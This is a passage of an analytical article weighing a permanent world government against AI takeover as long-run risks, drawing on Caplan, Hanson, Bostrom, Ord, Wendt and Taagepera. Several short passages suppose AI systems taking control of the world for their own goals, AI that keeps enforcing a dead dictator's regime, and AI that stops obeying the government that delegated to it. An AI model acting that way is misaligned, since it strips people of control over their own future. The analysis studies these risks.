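# Permanent World Government as a Long-Run Risk, Compared with AI Takeover

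## What a permanent world government is

A permanent world government is a single political authority over all of humanity that lasts for thousands of years or more. Some writers on the long-term future count it among the gravest risks people face. They think one government could come to rule the world through agreement, conquest or control of a decisive technology, and might then be impossible to remove. If it were cruel, or merely stagnant, it could prevent most of what humanity might otherwise achieve. "The totalitarian threat", an influential chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), warned that uniting the world against other dangers might be more dangerous than those dangers themselves. In the economist Robin Hanson's version of the worry, such a government would keep people from ever leaving for other stars. Most concern about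 the long-term future now centers on AI takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend take control of the world from humans. How the two risks compare depends a good deal on how each is defined.

### World government, singletons and totalitarian rule

A world government is one political authority that can make and enforce decisions over all of humanity, whatever its form or name. Scholars disagree about which institutions this requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, requires courts whose rulings states must accept, complete disarmament of states and regions, a world legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, requires only a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence and a procedure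 for making binding decisions about when to use it. Under Wendt's definition, countries could keep their armies, culture and local politics could stay local, and no single leader would need to have final authority.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a broader term, "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government, in which a moral code has spread until everyone finds it in their interest to obey it and to punish those who do not.

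A world government is also not always a singleton. Bostrom excludes one that rules the Earth while independent space colonies are within reach, and a loose federation that could not put down a serious rebellion would also lack the necessary power. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but that forecast is not specific to world government. It covers every kind of singleton, including several that involve no human government.

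Totalitarian rule is a separate concept, in which a regime seeks to control nearly all public and private life and suppresses all opposition. Caplan takes a standard list of its features from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. According to Caplan, the ambition to remake human nature connects these features. An authoritarian regime wants obedience and can leave much of life alone, so Caplan classes China after Mao's death as a dictatorship that was no longer totalitarian.

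A world government is not totalitarian by definition. Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", yet his highest political ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, and sees the danger in what it might later become. Totalitarian rule also need not be global. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be more stable than those of the twentieth century.

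### Lock-in and existential catastrophe

Lock-in is a state of affairs in which some institution or set of values is fixed for a very long time. It can be good, bad or neutral. *What is Lock-In?*, by the group Formation Research, counts the Great Wall of China as a lock-in, and gives a lasting rule against banning criticism as an example of one that might be good. The worry about permanent world government is strongest when the rulers' values are as fixed as the institution, which need not be the case. A world federation could keep its constitution for five thousand years while its laws, leaders and prevailing morality changed every generation.

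An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what they leave behind. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization standing but stuck in a form with little or no value. Ord, a philosopher, then divides dystopias according to who wants them:

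- In an *undesired* dystopia nobody does, but nobody can coordinate a way out. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help to kill anyone who refuses, so the system survives although every citizen hates it.
- In an *enforced* dystopia a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else.
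- In a *desired* dystopia people want the world they have, and are badly mistaken about its worth.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats lasting global totalitarianism as an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". A permanent world government fits that label only if a minority rules against the wishes of the rest and most of what is valuable has been lost. Caplan also imagines a regime that uses psychiatric drugs or genetic engineering to make the population docile, so that people want to do what the government asks. That would be a desired dystopia, and probably a much less violent one. A permanent world government that ruled well would not be a dystopia.

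### What "irreversible" and "permanent" mean

Writers who call a world government irreversible may mean any of three things. The first is that nobody inside it can remove it by revolt, coup, secession or vote. The second is that no outside power exists to defeat it. The third is that it does not decay, so each generation of rulers keeps both the ability and the will to rule.

A regime can be safe from its subjects and still be vulnerable to its own next leader. Caplan takes from Orwell a list of four ways in which ruling groups fall: foreign conquest, revolt by the masses, the rise of a discontented middle group, and the rulers' loss of confidence and willingness to govern. In his reading, Nazi Germany faced no serious internal opposition once Hitler was dictator, and only foreign armies ended it. The Soviet Union was not conquered and, on his account, faced no revolt it could not have suppressed.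 It collapsed largely because a reformer became leader and his colleagues had not made holding power their first priority.

By definition, a world government faces no threat from foreign states, provided that no independent society lives beyond its reach. No earlier empire was in that position. The definition does not rule out revolt or decay, and Kant expected a universal despotism to decay and "finally lapse into anarchy".

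A world government could also be permanent even if its rulers were not. Voters in a democratic world federation might be able to replace every officeholder at regular elections but have no lawful way to dissolve the federation or leave it. People who fear an everlasting dictator may not object to such a government.

"Permanent" also covers very different spans of time. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. The early version of the 80,000 Hours profile restated this as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and objected that the real risk was much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. That may well be right, but Caplan's estimate was not limited to perpetual regimes. The current version of the profile uses "stable totalitarianism" for a regime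 that keeps its grip for centuries or millennia, and elsewhere for one that lasts many millennia or forever. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers institutions that could last for millions of years or longer.

If humanity could survive for a million years, a regime that lasted a thousand would take up 0.1 percent of that time. It would be a horror for everyone who lived under it, but the loss of potential would depend on what it left behind. Ord's criterion for an existential catastrophe reflects this. He writes that a dystopia can qualify without lasting millions of years or being impossible to escape, but entering it must be a turning point that shuts off almost all of humanity's chances. When the regime ends, as he thinks every regime must, extinction or collapse must be much more likely than before, and recovery much less likely. Ord counts a tyranny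 that ends with those chances intact as a dark age. Anyone who claims that a thousand-year government would ruin the whole future therefore needs to explain what damage would outlast it.

### Hard cases

An institution is a world government if it covers enough of humanity and can enforce its decisions against its strongest members, whereas AI takeover depends on whose goals prevail.

The United Nations includes nearly every state, but it is not a world government. Any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto the use of force, and enforcement against weaker states is, as 80,000 Hours notes, slow and uneven. Bostrom calls the UN and its predecessor, the League of Nations, the most ambitious efforts so far to set up "limited forms of world government". Some scholars go further. The political theorist Robert Goodin's 2013 essay is titled "World Government Is Here!", and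 the legal scholar B. S. Chimni argues that bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund already amount to a "nascent global state" that serves transnational capital and powerful countries. Chimni's description is much more convincing for a poor country that depends on those bodies for loans and market access than for the United States or China. Because these bodies cannot compel their largest members, they do not govern the world.

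The European Union binds its members far more tightly, and Caplan judged in 2008 that Western and Central Europe had moved "perhaps half-way to regional government". But the Union is not a world government, since it covers only about one in eighteen of the world's people and a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020. It is still evidence about how a world government might form.

A worldwide treaty with its own enforcement force is harder to classify. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a European version in which the princes would form an irrevocable alliance, a permanent congress would judge their disputes, and all the members would make war on any that defied it. Modern proposals tend to divide authority instead. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give world institutions coercive power and the final say in some fields and leave states the final say in others. Another philosopher,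 Torbjörn Tännsjö, objects that someone must still decide which field a question belongs to, and that the system returns to anarchy unless a central authority can back that decision with sanctions.

Tännsjö's objection suggests that a force is a world government if it decides the limits of its own powers and can impose them on the largest states, but not if it only polices biological weapons under a mandate that its members can narrow or revoke. Many real proposals would fall between these two cases, and whether they count is open to dispute. The official mandate may not settle the question. Caplan points out that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

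It is also disputed whether a single dominant state that leaves the others nominally free would count as a world government. Such a state would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or power large enough to dominate everyone else, but the other states might keep their flags, parliaments and embassies. Wendt's definition would exclude it as long as the others did not accept its use of force as legitimate. A definition based only on power would include it if the others kept their independence only in matters the dominant state did not care about. The United States of the 1990s did not meet even the power-based definition, since it could not dictate to a nuclear-armed Russia or China. A state that stopped all others from arming but otherwise left them alone would be a borderline case under either definition.

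A dictator who rules the world through obedient AI heads a world government. This is not an AI takeover, because the AI carries out a human's wishes, however much of the governing it does. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explicitly separates the two. The note is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It lists a takeover by misaligned AI as one possible outcome and the growth of the first AGI project into a "de facto world government" as another. If that project were a private company whose AI systems answered to its chief executive, the chief executive could become a de facto dictator.

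An AI that rules for its own ends counts as a case of AI takeover, even if it keeps people alive and gives them laws. If it had no rival, it would also be a singleton. The definition of a world government, read literally, might include it too, but counting the same outcome under both risks would distort any comparison of their probabilities.

80,000 Hours describes a case between these, in which a dictator instructs an AI to preserve the regime and the AI continues to do so long after the dictator's death. This is best classed as a world government because the AI still pursues the goals a person gave it, although one could object that no living person could override the system. A human world government could also give way to an AI takeover if it handed its administration to AI systems that later stopped obeying it.

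### The argument in four premises

In a form general enough to cover both Caplan's version and Hanson's, the argument runs as follows.

1. A world government is fairly likely to form at some point.
2. A world government, once formed, could be permanent: its subjects could not remove it, no outsider would exist to defeat it, and it would not decay.
3. A permanent world government would mean the loss of a great part of what humanity could otherwise achieve.
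4. The probability of this outcome is high enough to matter beside the probability of AI takeover. That probability is the chance that a world government forms, multiplied by the chance that it is permanent if it forms, multiplied by the chance that the loss is great if it is permanent.

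## Robin Hanson's argument about leaving Earth

Hanson thinks the biggest obstacle to humanity spreading among the stars is "a stable restrictive world govt". He makes the case in *Our Likely Future Filter*, a short post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, probably published on July 24, 2026. His argument requires a government that would last far longer than Caplan's thousand-year regime, but the government need not be cruel.

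### The great filter

The great filter is Hanson's term for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilization visible across space. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the observation that space near Earth seems dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of producing life that expands and lasts. The 2026 post puts the number of apparently lifeless planets at about 10²⁴. The obstacles might include the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells, the evolution of intelligence, and something humanity must still overcome to reach the stars.

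Hanson measures the filter in powers of ten, so even a small remaining share would be bad news. In *Beware future filters* (2010), he assumed 10²⁰ stars, none of which had produced a visible civilization, and supposed that a tenth of the filter still lay ahead. A tenth of twenty powers of ten is two, or a factor of 100, so humanity's chance of expanding visibly would be below 1%. With 10²⁴ planets, the same share would leave a chance of about 0.4%.

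This arithmetic is not enough to determine how much of the filter remains. Hanson calls his own answer, "a substantial amount", a best guess. The silence of the sky is also weak evidence for any particular danger ahead. Suppose that 99 of every 100 civilizations at humanity's stage had governments that confined them to their home planets. This would account for only two of the 24 powers of ten, and earlier obstacles would still have to explain the rest. An empty sky is compatible with a very high risk of confinement and with almost none, so the case for the risk has to rest on Hanson's reading of history.

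Hanson distinguishes "try-try" steps, which life can keep attempting until it succeeds, from "try-once" steps, which it passes or fails within a cosmically short time. His older post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* considers several try-try steps that must all succeed before a planet becomes uninhabitable. On the rare planets where they do, each step takes a similar length of time, and about as much time remains after the last one. The time Earth has left is therefore a rough guide to how long each of these steps takes. Hanson concludes that another try-try step would take hundreds of millions of years. Humanity will probably either leave Earth or lose the chance much sooner than that. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, he called a million years plenty of time to start an expanding civilization. Any remaining obstacle must therefore be a try-once step.

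Hanson's figure for the time left for life on Earth has shrunk. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* cites an estimate of 1.75 to 3.25 billion years, *Two Types of Future Filters* uses 1.5 billion, and the 2026 post uses half a billion. With 1.5 billion years left, hard steps should be roughly that far apart, and Hanson inferred that none had occurred in the past half billion years, when animals evolved. If so, evolution could rebuild intelligent life after almost any disaster. If only half a billion years remain, that inference is much weaker, and human-level intelligence might have been a hard step. Hanson has a separate reason to doubt that it was, because brains have grown fairly steadily over the past half billion years.

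### From a merging culture to a single government

Hanson forecasts a world government by extrapolating two trends. People have been talking, traveling and trading across borders more and more, and their cultures have been merging into one that changes quickly and is prone to moral outrage. States have also grown in capacity, scope, scale and centralization. If both trends continue, he expects a world-scale government that is relatively "totalitarian", by which he means that it would intervene in more of life, often on moral grounds, and would be better at achieving its ends, including suppressing dissent that might bring it down. This standard is looser than the one Caplan takes from Pipes, and the filter argument does not require even that much, because a liberal world federation with free elections would confine humanity just as effectively if it banned starships.

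Hanson's post *Dangers of Competent Governance* considers why states grew. Ancient governments mostly ran a small part of society. Egypt and China were partial exceptions, which Hanson connects with large-scale irrigation, because it gave a central authority more coordination problems to solve. Elsewhere, he suggests, governments did little because they were worse than competition at running things. Both states and private organizations have grown enormously in the last few centuries, and Hanson thinks this may be the most important change of the industrial era. One plausible cause is that governance became more competent. He also mentions a growing taste for being governed, and harder coordination problems as war, production, trade and culture grew in scale. His forecast depends on which cause mattered most. If competence drove the growth of states, they should keep growing as administration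 improves, but if war drove it, a long peace might stop it well short of a world government.

The merging of cultures also contributes to what Hanson calls cultural drift. In his account, until a few centuries ago most societies had customs that helped them survive and multiply, because many small cultures competed and those with harmful customs tended to lose out. A few large cultures under little pressure can keep harmful customs for a long time before anything corrects them. Hanson's *Our Slapdash Cultural Change* attributes the problem to a lack of feedback, because a new norm has already spread and become entrenched by the time anyone can clearly see its effects. Hanson considers drift the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility, according to his university homepage.

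Hanson accepts that drift might bring down the present civilization before it unites, but he expects a new world civilization to replace it and the same trends to resume. He also expects those trends to continue if human-level AIs come to dominate society, since he thinks few long-run dangers are specific to AI.

### The four endpoints

Hanson sees four ways this history could end. He hopes for free colonization, in which expeditions leave the solar system under little control from home, settle other stars, and soon fill the galaxy with enough variety for cultures to compete again. When a reader objected that nobody would want to live with a five-year delay on every message, Hanson replied that the delay is what would break up the single culture. But the people who stay on Earth would soon have to contest control of their own territory with descendants of the colonists, who might be arbitrarily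 strange and powerful.

Another possibility is a catastrophe so severe that no new civilization arises in the half billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. Hanson thinks this would be hard to cause, because life should evolve again after even very large disasters, and he does not think a full-scale nuclear war today would be enough. He is probably right about nuclear war, which would probably leave human survivors. His confidence about larger disasters is harder to justify now that his estimate of the time left is a third of what it once was. If intelligence was a hard step, half a billion years may be too short for it to evolve again.

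Hanson finds controlled colonization the least plausible outcome. Earth's government would let expeditions leave, but bind them so tightly and permanently that they could never challenge Earth or start a new competition among cultures. He calls this "crazy hard" and includes it only for completeness. Distance is one difficulty, since news of a rebellion 25 light years away would take 25 years to reach Earth. A month after Hanson's post, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discussed using superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy", a future in which everyone sets up their own kind of society with no authority above them. An AI overseer that travels with the colonists would not have to wait for orders from Earth. If such overseers could remain faithful to their instructions for millions of years, controlled colonization would be much easier than Hanson supposes.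 It also may not belong in the filter, because a tightly governed civilization that spread across the galaxy could be just as visible from far away as a free one.

The remaining endpoint is confinement, in which a world government becomes so entrenched that it is effectively immortal and stops every colonizing expedition from leaving. *Two Types of Future Filters* suggests that rulers limited to one star system might fear that colonists would escape their control and eventually become more powerful than them. They could suppress the technology for interstellar travel, or allow it but forbid its use for expansion. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* offers a less selfish motive. Hundreds of thousands of independent actors might each have some chance of starting a galactic disaster, so a very demanding system of governance would have to be in place before colonization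 began. A world government could accept that argument in good faith and never judge the system ready.

Hanson considers confinement the largest part of the future filter, mainly because the other two failures are much harder to bring about. A catastrophe would have to prevent evolution from starting again, and controlled colonization would require governing across great distances, whereas a confining government would only have to hold one planet. He expects that to become easier with time. Once technological innovation ends, no new invention will threaten the regime, and it will not need to be flexible or creative as long as it maintains its existing capacities. He adds that if any UFOs have been aliens, confinement probably happened to those aliens.

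Hanson was less sure in the earlier *Two Types of Future Filters*, where he described a permanent lockdown as "not a terribly likely scenario" and found it hard to imagine one lasting as long as advanced civilization did. He was about equally worried by disasters of "too little coordination", which a world government might prevent, and of "too much coordination", which it would cause. The 2026 post adds the trends in culture and government, which are relevant to whether a world government will form. Its only new consideration about whether such a government could last is the end of innovation.

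The list of endpoints also omits a free Earth that nobody chooses to leave. One reader doubted that anyone would pay for a slow, risky interstellar voyage, noting that people have not even colonized the deep ocean as insurance against asteroids. Hanson replied that starships could become far cheaper over the coming millennia. His reply is reasonable given how much time there is and that only one group would have to be willing to go, which also means a ban would have to stop every such group.

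### Futarchy and the competent world government

Hanson has worried about world government for years, but he long saw little immediate danger because he thought present forms of government were unfit to run a world. He writes in *Beware Competent World Govt* that they seem to become less competent and less accountable at larger scales, and that a world government would meet strong resistance, look illegitimate to many people, and probably not last long if it were created anyway. He had earlier predicted that a first attempt would promise more than it could deliver and, with no foreign enemy to unite people, would inspire less loyalty than nations do.

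Hanson became more concerned because of futarchy, a form of government he invented. In a futarchy, people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. The legislature first agrees on a measure of success, such as average income over the next thirty years, adjusted for health and leisure. When someone proposes a policy, traders in one market bet on what that measure will be if the government adopts the policy, and traders in another bet on what it will be if the government does not. If the first market gives a clearly higher figure, the policy becomes law. The exchange then cancels the bets in the second market and settles those in the first when the result is known. Anyone who sees that a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so in theory the markets gather information that politicians and voters lack or ignore.

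Hanson hopes futarchy will be vastly more competent than existing systems. If it is, organizations of all kinds should be able to grow larger, because bad governance now does much to limit their size. National alliances could grow too, and a world government might become workable. Futarchy would not by itself make such a government legitimate or end resistance to it, but Hanson thinks it might help the government manage both problems.

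Hanson thinks a large regional futarchy might get humanity to the stars if its goal were one that a collapsing civilization could not achieve. *The End Of Culture* suggests the goal of having a million people living in space by an early date. It also recommends that people steer culture deliberately instead of letting it evolve by accident. To do so, they would have to learn how to manage cultures, adopt governments that can achieve the goals assigned to them, and come to value adaptation more than they do now. Hanson expects the change of values to be the hardest of these. People who could steer culture this well but held other values could instead keep humanity from leaving Earth.

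In Hanson's fairly mild example of a bad goal, a world futarchy must preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime. If someone asked this government for permission to launch a colony ship, traders would consider whether independent colonists might one day threaten it. If they thought so, market prices would favor refusing, even if there were no tyrant and nobody involved disliked space travel.

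*Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that stronger governance would make places with maladaptive goals decline faster and places with adaptive goals do much better. Hanson expects this variation to be good for adaptation in the long run, though the transition might be painful. But this requires many governments, so that successful ones can replace or instruct the failures. A world futarchy would have a single set of goals, and there would be no other governments whose results could show that those goals were wrong.

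Futarchy is weak evidence that a government could last for half a billion years. No country has ever been governed by it. A bet on whether a regime will exist in ten thousand years cannot pay off within a trader's lifetime, so traders would have to bet on a nearer-term indicator, which might look healthy while the regime decayed. The government would also control the courts and the official statistics that settle the bets.

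The government in Hanson's own example would not be permanent either. He imagines the futarchy suppressing its rivals while cultural drift shrinks the population "comfortably toward extinction". Once humans were gone, nobody would be left to enforce the ban on leaving. By Hanson's reasoning about catastrophes, another intelligent species might then have hundreds of millions of years to evolve. To confine life to Earth for good, a government would have to keep its own population from dwindling as well as prevent rivals from emerging.

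### Competition, recovery and cycles of collapse

One reader accused Hanson of wanting a game that nobody wins. He favors competition among cultures but fears the world government that might result, even though a culture that had beaten all the others should count as the best by his own standard. Hanson replied that he can consistently want competition to continue rather than end with a single winner. That seems correct. Victory shows that a culture was well adapted to the contest, but Hanson's theory gives no reason to expect it to stay that way after its rivals have gone. The reader then made the better point that something has to prevent any one competitor from winning outright, as antitrust law does in markets, and an authority able to stop any culture on Earth from winning would itself be a world government. Distance could keep cultures around different stars separate without any such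 authority. Hanson has no equivalent for Earth, so he has to hope that some people leave before one culture wins.

Another reader questioned whether *Our Likely Future Filter* treats time consistently. If half a billion years is long enough for life to recover from almost any catastrophe, it ought to be long enough for people to escape from almost any government. A government would resist each attempt to escape, whereas nothing tries to prevent recovery from an asteroid impact, but resisting for that long would be very difficult. To have an even chance of surviving for half a billion years, a government would need an average annual risk of collapse below about one in 700 million. Ancient Egypt, which a third reader proposed as the longest-lasting civilization, survived for three or four thousand years. The government would also have to withstand or avert every natural disaster in that time.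 The past half billion years have included about five mass extinctions, and even a disaster from which life could easily recover might end a government.

In response, Hanson defended only the permanence of free colonization, arguing that nothing could reverse it once colonists had filled the galaxy. This is plausible, but it makes his ranking harder to defend, because confinement has to hold in every year that starships are possible to stop free colonization from succeeding even once.

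Cultural drift adds to the difficulty. Hanson says that cultures probably decay without rivals, and that a world government's culture would have none. Replying to a reader, he suggested that a stable restrictive government might appear only after many cycles of civilizations rising and falling. In October 2026, introducing a post called *Directed Culture Trials*, he wrote that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation.

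The appeal to cycles does explain how a stable regime could arise despite drift. Most world governments would decay, and each collapse would make room for another attempt. Suppose a cycle takes ten thousand years and one government in ten thousand lasts permanently. Half a billion years would allow 50,000 attempts, with a more than 99% chance that at least one would succeed. On this view, though, the first world government is very unlikely to be permanent.

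Each time civilization falls and starts again, humanity gets another chance to leave Earth. Let *a* be the chance that a given cycle ends in free colonization and *b* the chance that it ends in permanent confinement, with any other outcome leading to a new cycle. If there is time for enough cycles, and no catastrophe ends them for good, the probability of confinement is *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at one in a thousand and *b* at one in ten thousand, that is about 9%. For humanity's chance of escape to be as low as 1%, a typical cycle would have to be 99 times as likely to end in permanent confinement as in free colonization. Hanson does not estimate either number. The cycles also undermine his claim that humanity tries the remaining step only once, because a step that can be attempted thousands of times is much closer to what he describes as a try-try step.

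Hanson's best response would be that free colonization is extremely unlikely in any one cycle, and that temporary governments might be enough to make it so. Suppose that in nearly every cycle the world unites before anyone can build a starship, and that the industry needed to build one collapses when the government does. A succession of governments that each lasted a few thousand years could then keep everyone on Earth about as well as a permanent one. Hanson's trends give some support to the idea that unification comes first, since he describes government growing over centuries and expects starships to become cheap over millennia. But he does not argue that industry would collapse along with the government. If a world government broke up into rival states that kept its technology, some of them might well send people to other stars. Without an argument that industry would collapse, the appeal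 to cycles shows that permanent confinement is possible, but not that it is the most likely way for humanity to fail to leave.

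## Whether the world's states are likely to unite

Hanson forecasts a world government from a few centuries of trends. Anthropologists and political scientists have extrapolated from several thousand years of history, and their most recent projection puts a single world state more than 1,500 years away. International relations theorists have reasoned instead from how states behave, and some expect the world to unite much sooner.

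### Fewer and larger states

Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, called the trend toward a world state irresistible. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the world held about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By the time of the lecture, there were 193.

Carneiro argued that states grew through wars whose losers had nowhere to go. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move elsewhere in the forest and farm about as well as before. On the coast of Peru, desert, mountains and sea enclosed each farming valley, so once the land filled up, defeated villages had to stay and submit. Conquest combined villages into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into states. By this reasoning, the losers of wars today are also trapped, because existing states claim almost all the habitable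 land. Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily, so a world state would also have to form by conquest, which he thought would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

A simple count of states gives Nauru the same weight as China. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" that gives large states more weight. It is the square of the world's total land area divided by the sum of the squares of each state's area. Three equal states have an effective number of 3. If one state held half the land and the other two a quarter each, the number would be about 2.7. It reaches 1 only when a single state holds all the land.

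Taagepera, a political scientist, took most of the states' areas from historical atlases going back to 3000 BC and fitted a curve that falls by a constant percentage each year. By area, the effective number of states fell from as many as a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. The fitted curve falls by about 0.19% a year and reaches 1 around the year 3800. By population, the effective number fell from about a thousand to 15, and the curve reaches 1 around 4300. If both measures are made to reach 1 in the same year, that year is about 4000.

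*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updates these projections. Their companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extrapolates the share of land and people held by the largest state. The table includes three earlier projections that Taagepera reports, by Raoul Naroll, Louis Marano and Carneiro.

| Author and year | What the author extrapolated | Projected date of a single state |
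|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of past empires | 2200 (50% chance) |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Share held by the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

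Naroll's date looks less credible now because he assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later.

The later dates are also somewhat doubtful. An effective number cannot fall below 1, so the curve must stop falling at some point, and the data don't show that it will stop at one state rather than five. Past empires also set many of their size records by claiming desert, steppe and tundra. Taagepera points out that states have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any new record will require conquest or a merger.

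The population figures give the least support for expecting unification. By that measure, the effective number of states was already down to about 5 around AD 100. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had tripled by 1995, so these figures show no trend toward a single state over the past nineteen centuries. Population is arguably the better measure here, since governing the world mostly means governing its people.

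Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions, but they consider a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, which works best if the world unites before anyone can build a starship. He expects starships to become cheap over roughly the same period.

### More states since 1945

The number of states has risen sharply since the Second World War. The UN had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 now, according to the United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record*. These figures overstate the increase, because some old countries, such as Sweden and Siam, joined later. A count of all independent countries rises from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, mainly because the European colonial empires ended and the Soviet Union later collapsed. The effective number of states by area also rose in Taagepera's data, from 9 in 1925, when the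 British Empire was at its largest, to 24 in 1995.

*Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, by Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, connects political separatism with free trade. When countries restrict trade, firms sell mainly within their own borders, so people in a large country benefit from its large market. Free trade lets firms in a small country sell to the whole world, so a linguistic or ethnic group can have its own government without becoming poor. *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, by Alesina and Spolaore, adds democratization as a cause. Voters in a region can campaign to leave a country, which an emperor's subjects could rarely do.

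The nineteenth century does not fit the trade explanation well. Trade more than quadrupled as a share of world output, yet the number of sovereign states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 on the eve of the First World War. Open trade evidently makes small states viable, but to survive they also need neighbors who leave them alone.

The economic theory does not rule out a world state. If small states are attractive because people prefer to share a government with others like themselves, the merging world culture Hanson describes would make small states less attractive. But people have little economic reason to want a world state while trade stays open. If trade closed, large countries would regain their advantage, and a few rival blocs would be more likely than a world state.

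The world may not fragment much further either. Taagepera calculated that if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, and Tibet, Kashmir and India's Sikh region became independent, the effective number by area would still be below 30. The increase since 1945 came largely from the end of the colonial empires, and few such empires remain.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

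Wendt (2003) makes a much bolder forecast in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. He guesses that a world state, with a global monopoly on legitimate force, will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

The argument starts from military technology, since states with no authority above them have to match each other's weapons, which makes war steadily more destructive. Wendt does not think this is enough to unite them. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power that attacks another cannot expect to survive, so states may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. States may also distrust each other too much to create a common authority, even if it would make them all safer.

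He therefore adds what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to treat them as having rights and standing, both as individuals and as members of a nation, and they will sometimes risk their lives for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because those who lack it resist. It also gives the stronger side little satisfaction, since respect from someone you hold in contempt is not worth much. As states come to recognize each other, they begin to think of themselves as members of one group. Wendt describes five stages, though he allows that the world might skip some or temporarily slip back:

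1. **A system of states.** States regard each other as enemies without rights. A strong state may conquer the others, but its empire will eventually break up unless it recognizes the people it has conquered. States of equal strength wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. **A society of states.** States accept each other's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648, but still fight limited wars for territory and other gains. As war becomes deadlier, people grow less willing to die for such gains and press their leaders to find other means.
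3. **A world society.** States settle their disputes peacefully. If a revolution produces an aggressive state, however, nobody has a duty to help its victims.
4. **Collective security.** States treat a threat to one as a threat to all. Each can still withdraw, rearm and decide that outsiders no longer have rights.
5. **A world state.** A common authority can enforce the duty to respect others, and members can no longer opt out.

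Great powers have the least to gain from the last step toward a world state because they can already protect themselves. Wendt expects that advantage to erode as small states and groups such as al-Qaeda acquire more destructive weapons and medium-sized states federate to balance the great powers. He thinks even the United States will eventually prefer enforceable law to a growing number of threats.

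This last step is the least convincing. Wendt defends it mainly by arguing that recognition that nobody can enforce is not really recognition, which is closer to a definition than an observation about what people want. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and the two countries have been at peace ever since. Neither seems to want a common government to guarantee it.

The theory is also hard to test. Wendt counts decolonization as progress toward a world state because he thinks nations must win recognition before they can willingly join something larger. Mergers and breakups of states therefore both fit his theory. His comparison with a growing animal supports a weaker conclusion than inevitability. A puppy becomes a dog unless disease or death intervenes, and a nuclear war could similarly prevent a world state from forming.

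The main published criticism is political scientist Vaughn Shannon's *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005). Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning he thinks shared ideas and identities shape how states behave and that people can change them. Shannon argues that Wendt's theory both relies on people's choices and neglects them. For a constructivist, history can move backward as well as forward, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. In their exchange, Wendt replies in part that thinking about an end state makes people aware of how their everyday actions contribute to it or fail to. That may be a good reason to think about a world state, but it is not evidence that one will form.

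Wendt thinks a despotic world empire would be unstable, and that only a world state whose members recognize each other as equals could last. If he is right, a lasting world state should be less alarming than the one Caplan fears.

### A looser world system

Jebari and Adler (2025) reach a more modest conclusion from a wider range of theories. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, they argue that humanity, if it survives, will probably come under a "world system of governance", which they expect to reduce the risk of extinction. They define this as a system that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, has an authority that states accept as legitimate for settling disputes, and makes cooperation much easier.

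They draw on three schools of thought:

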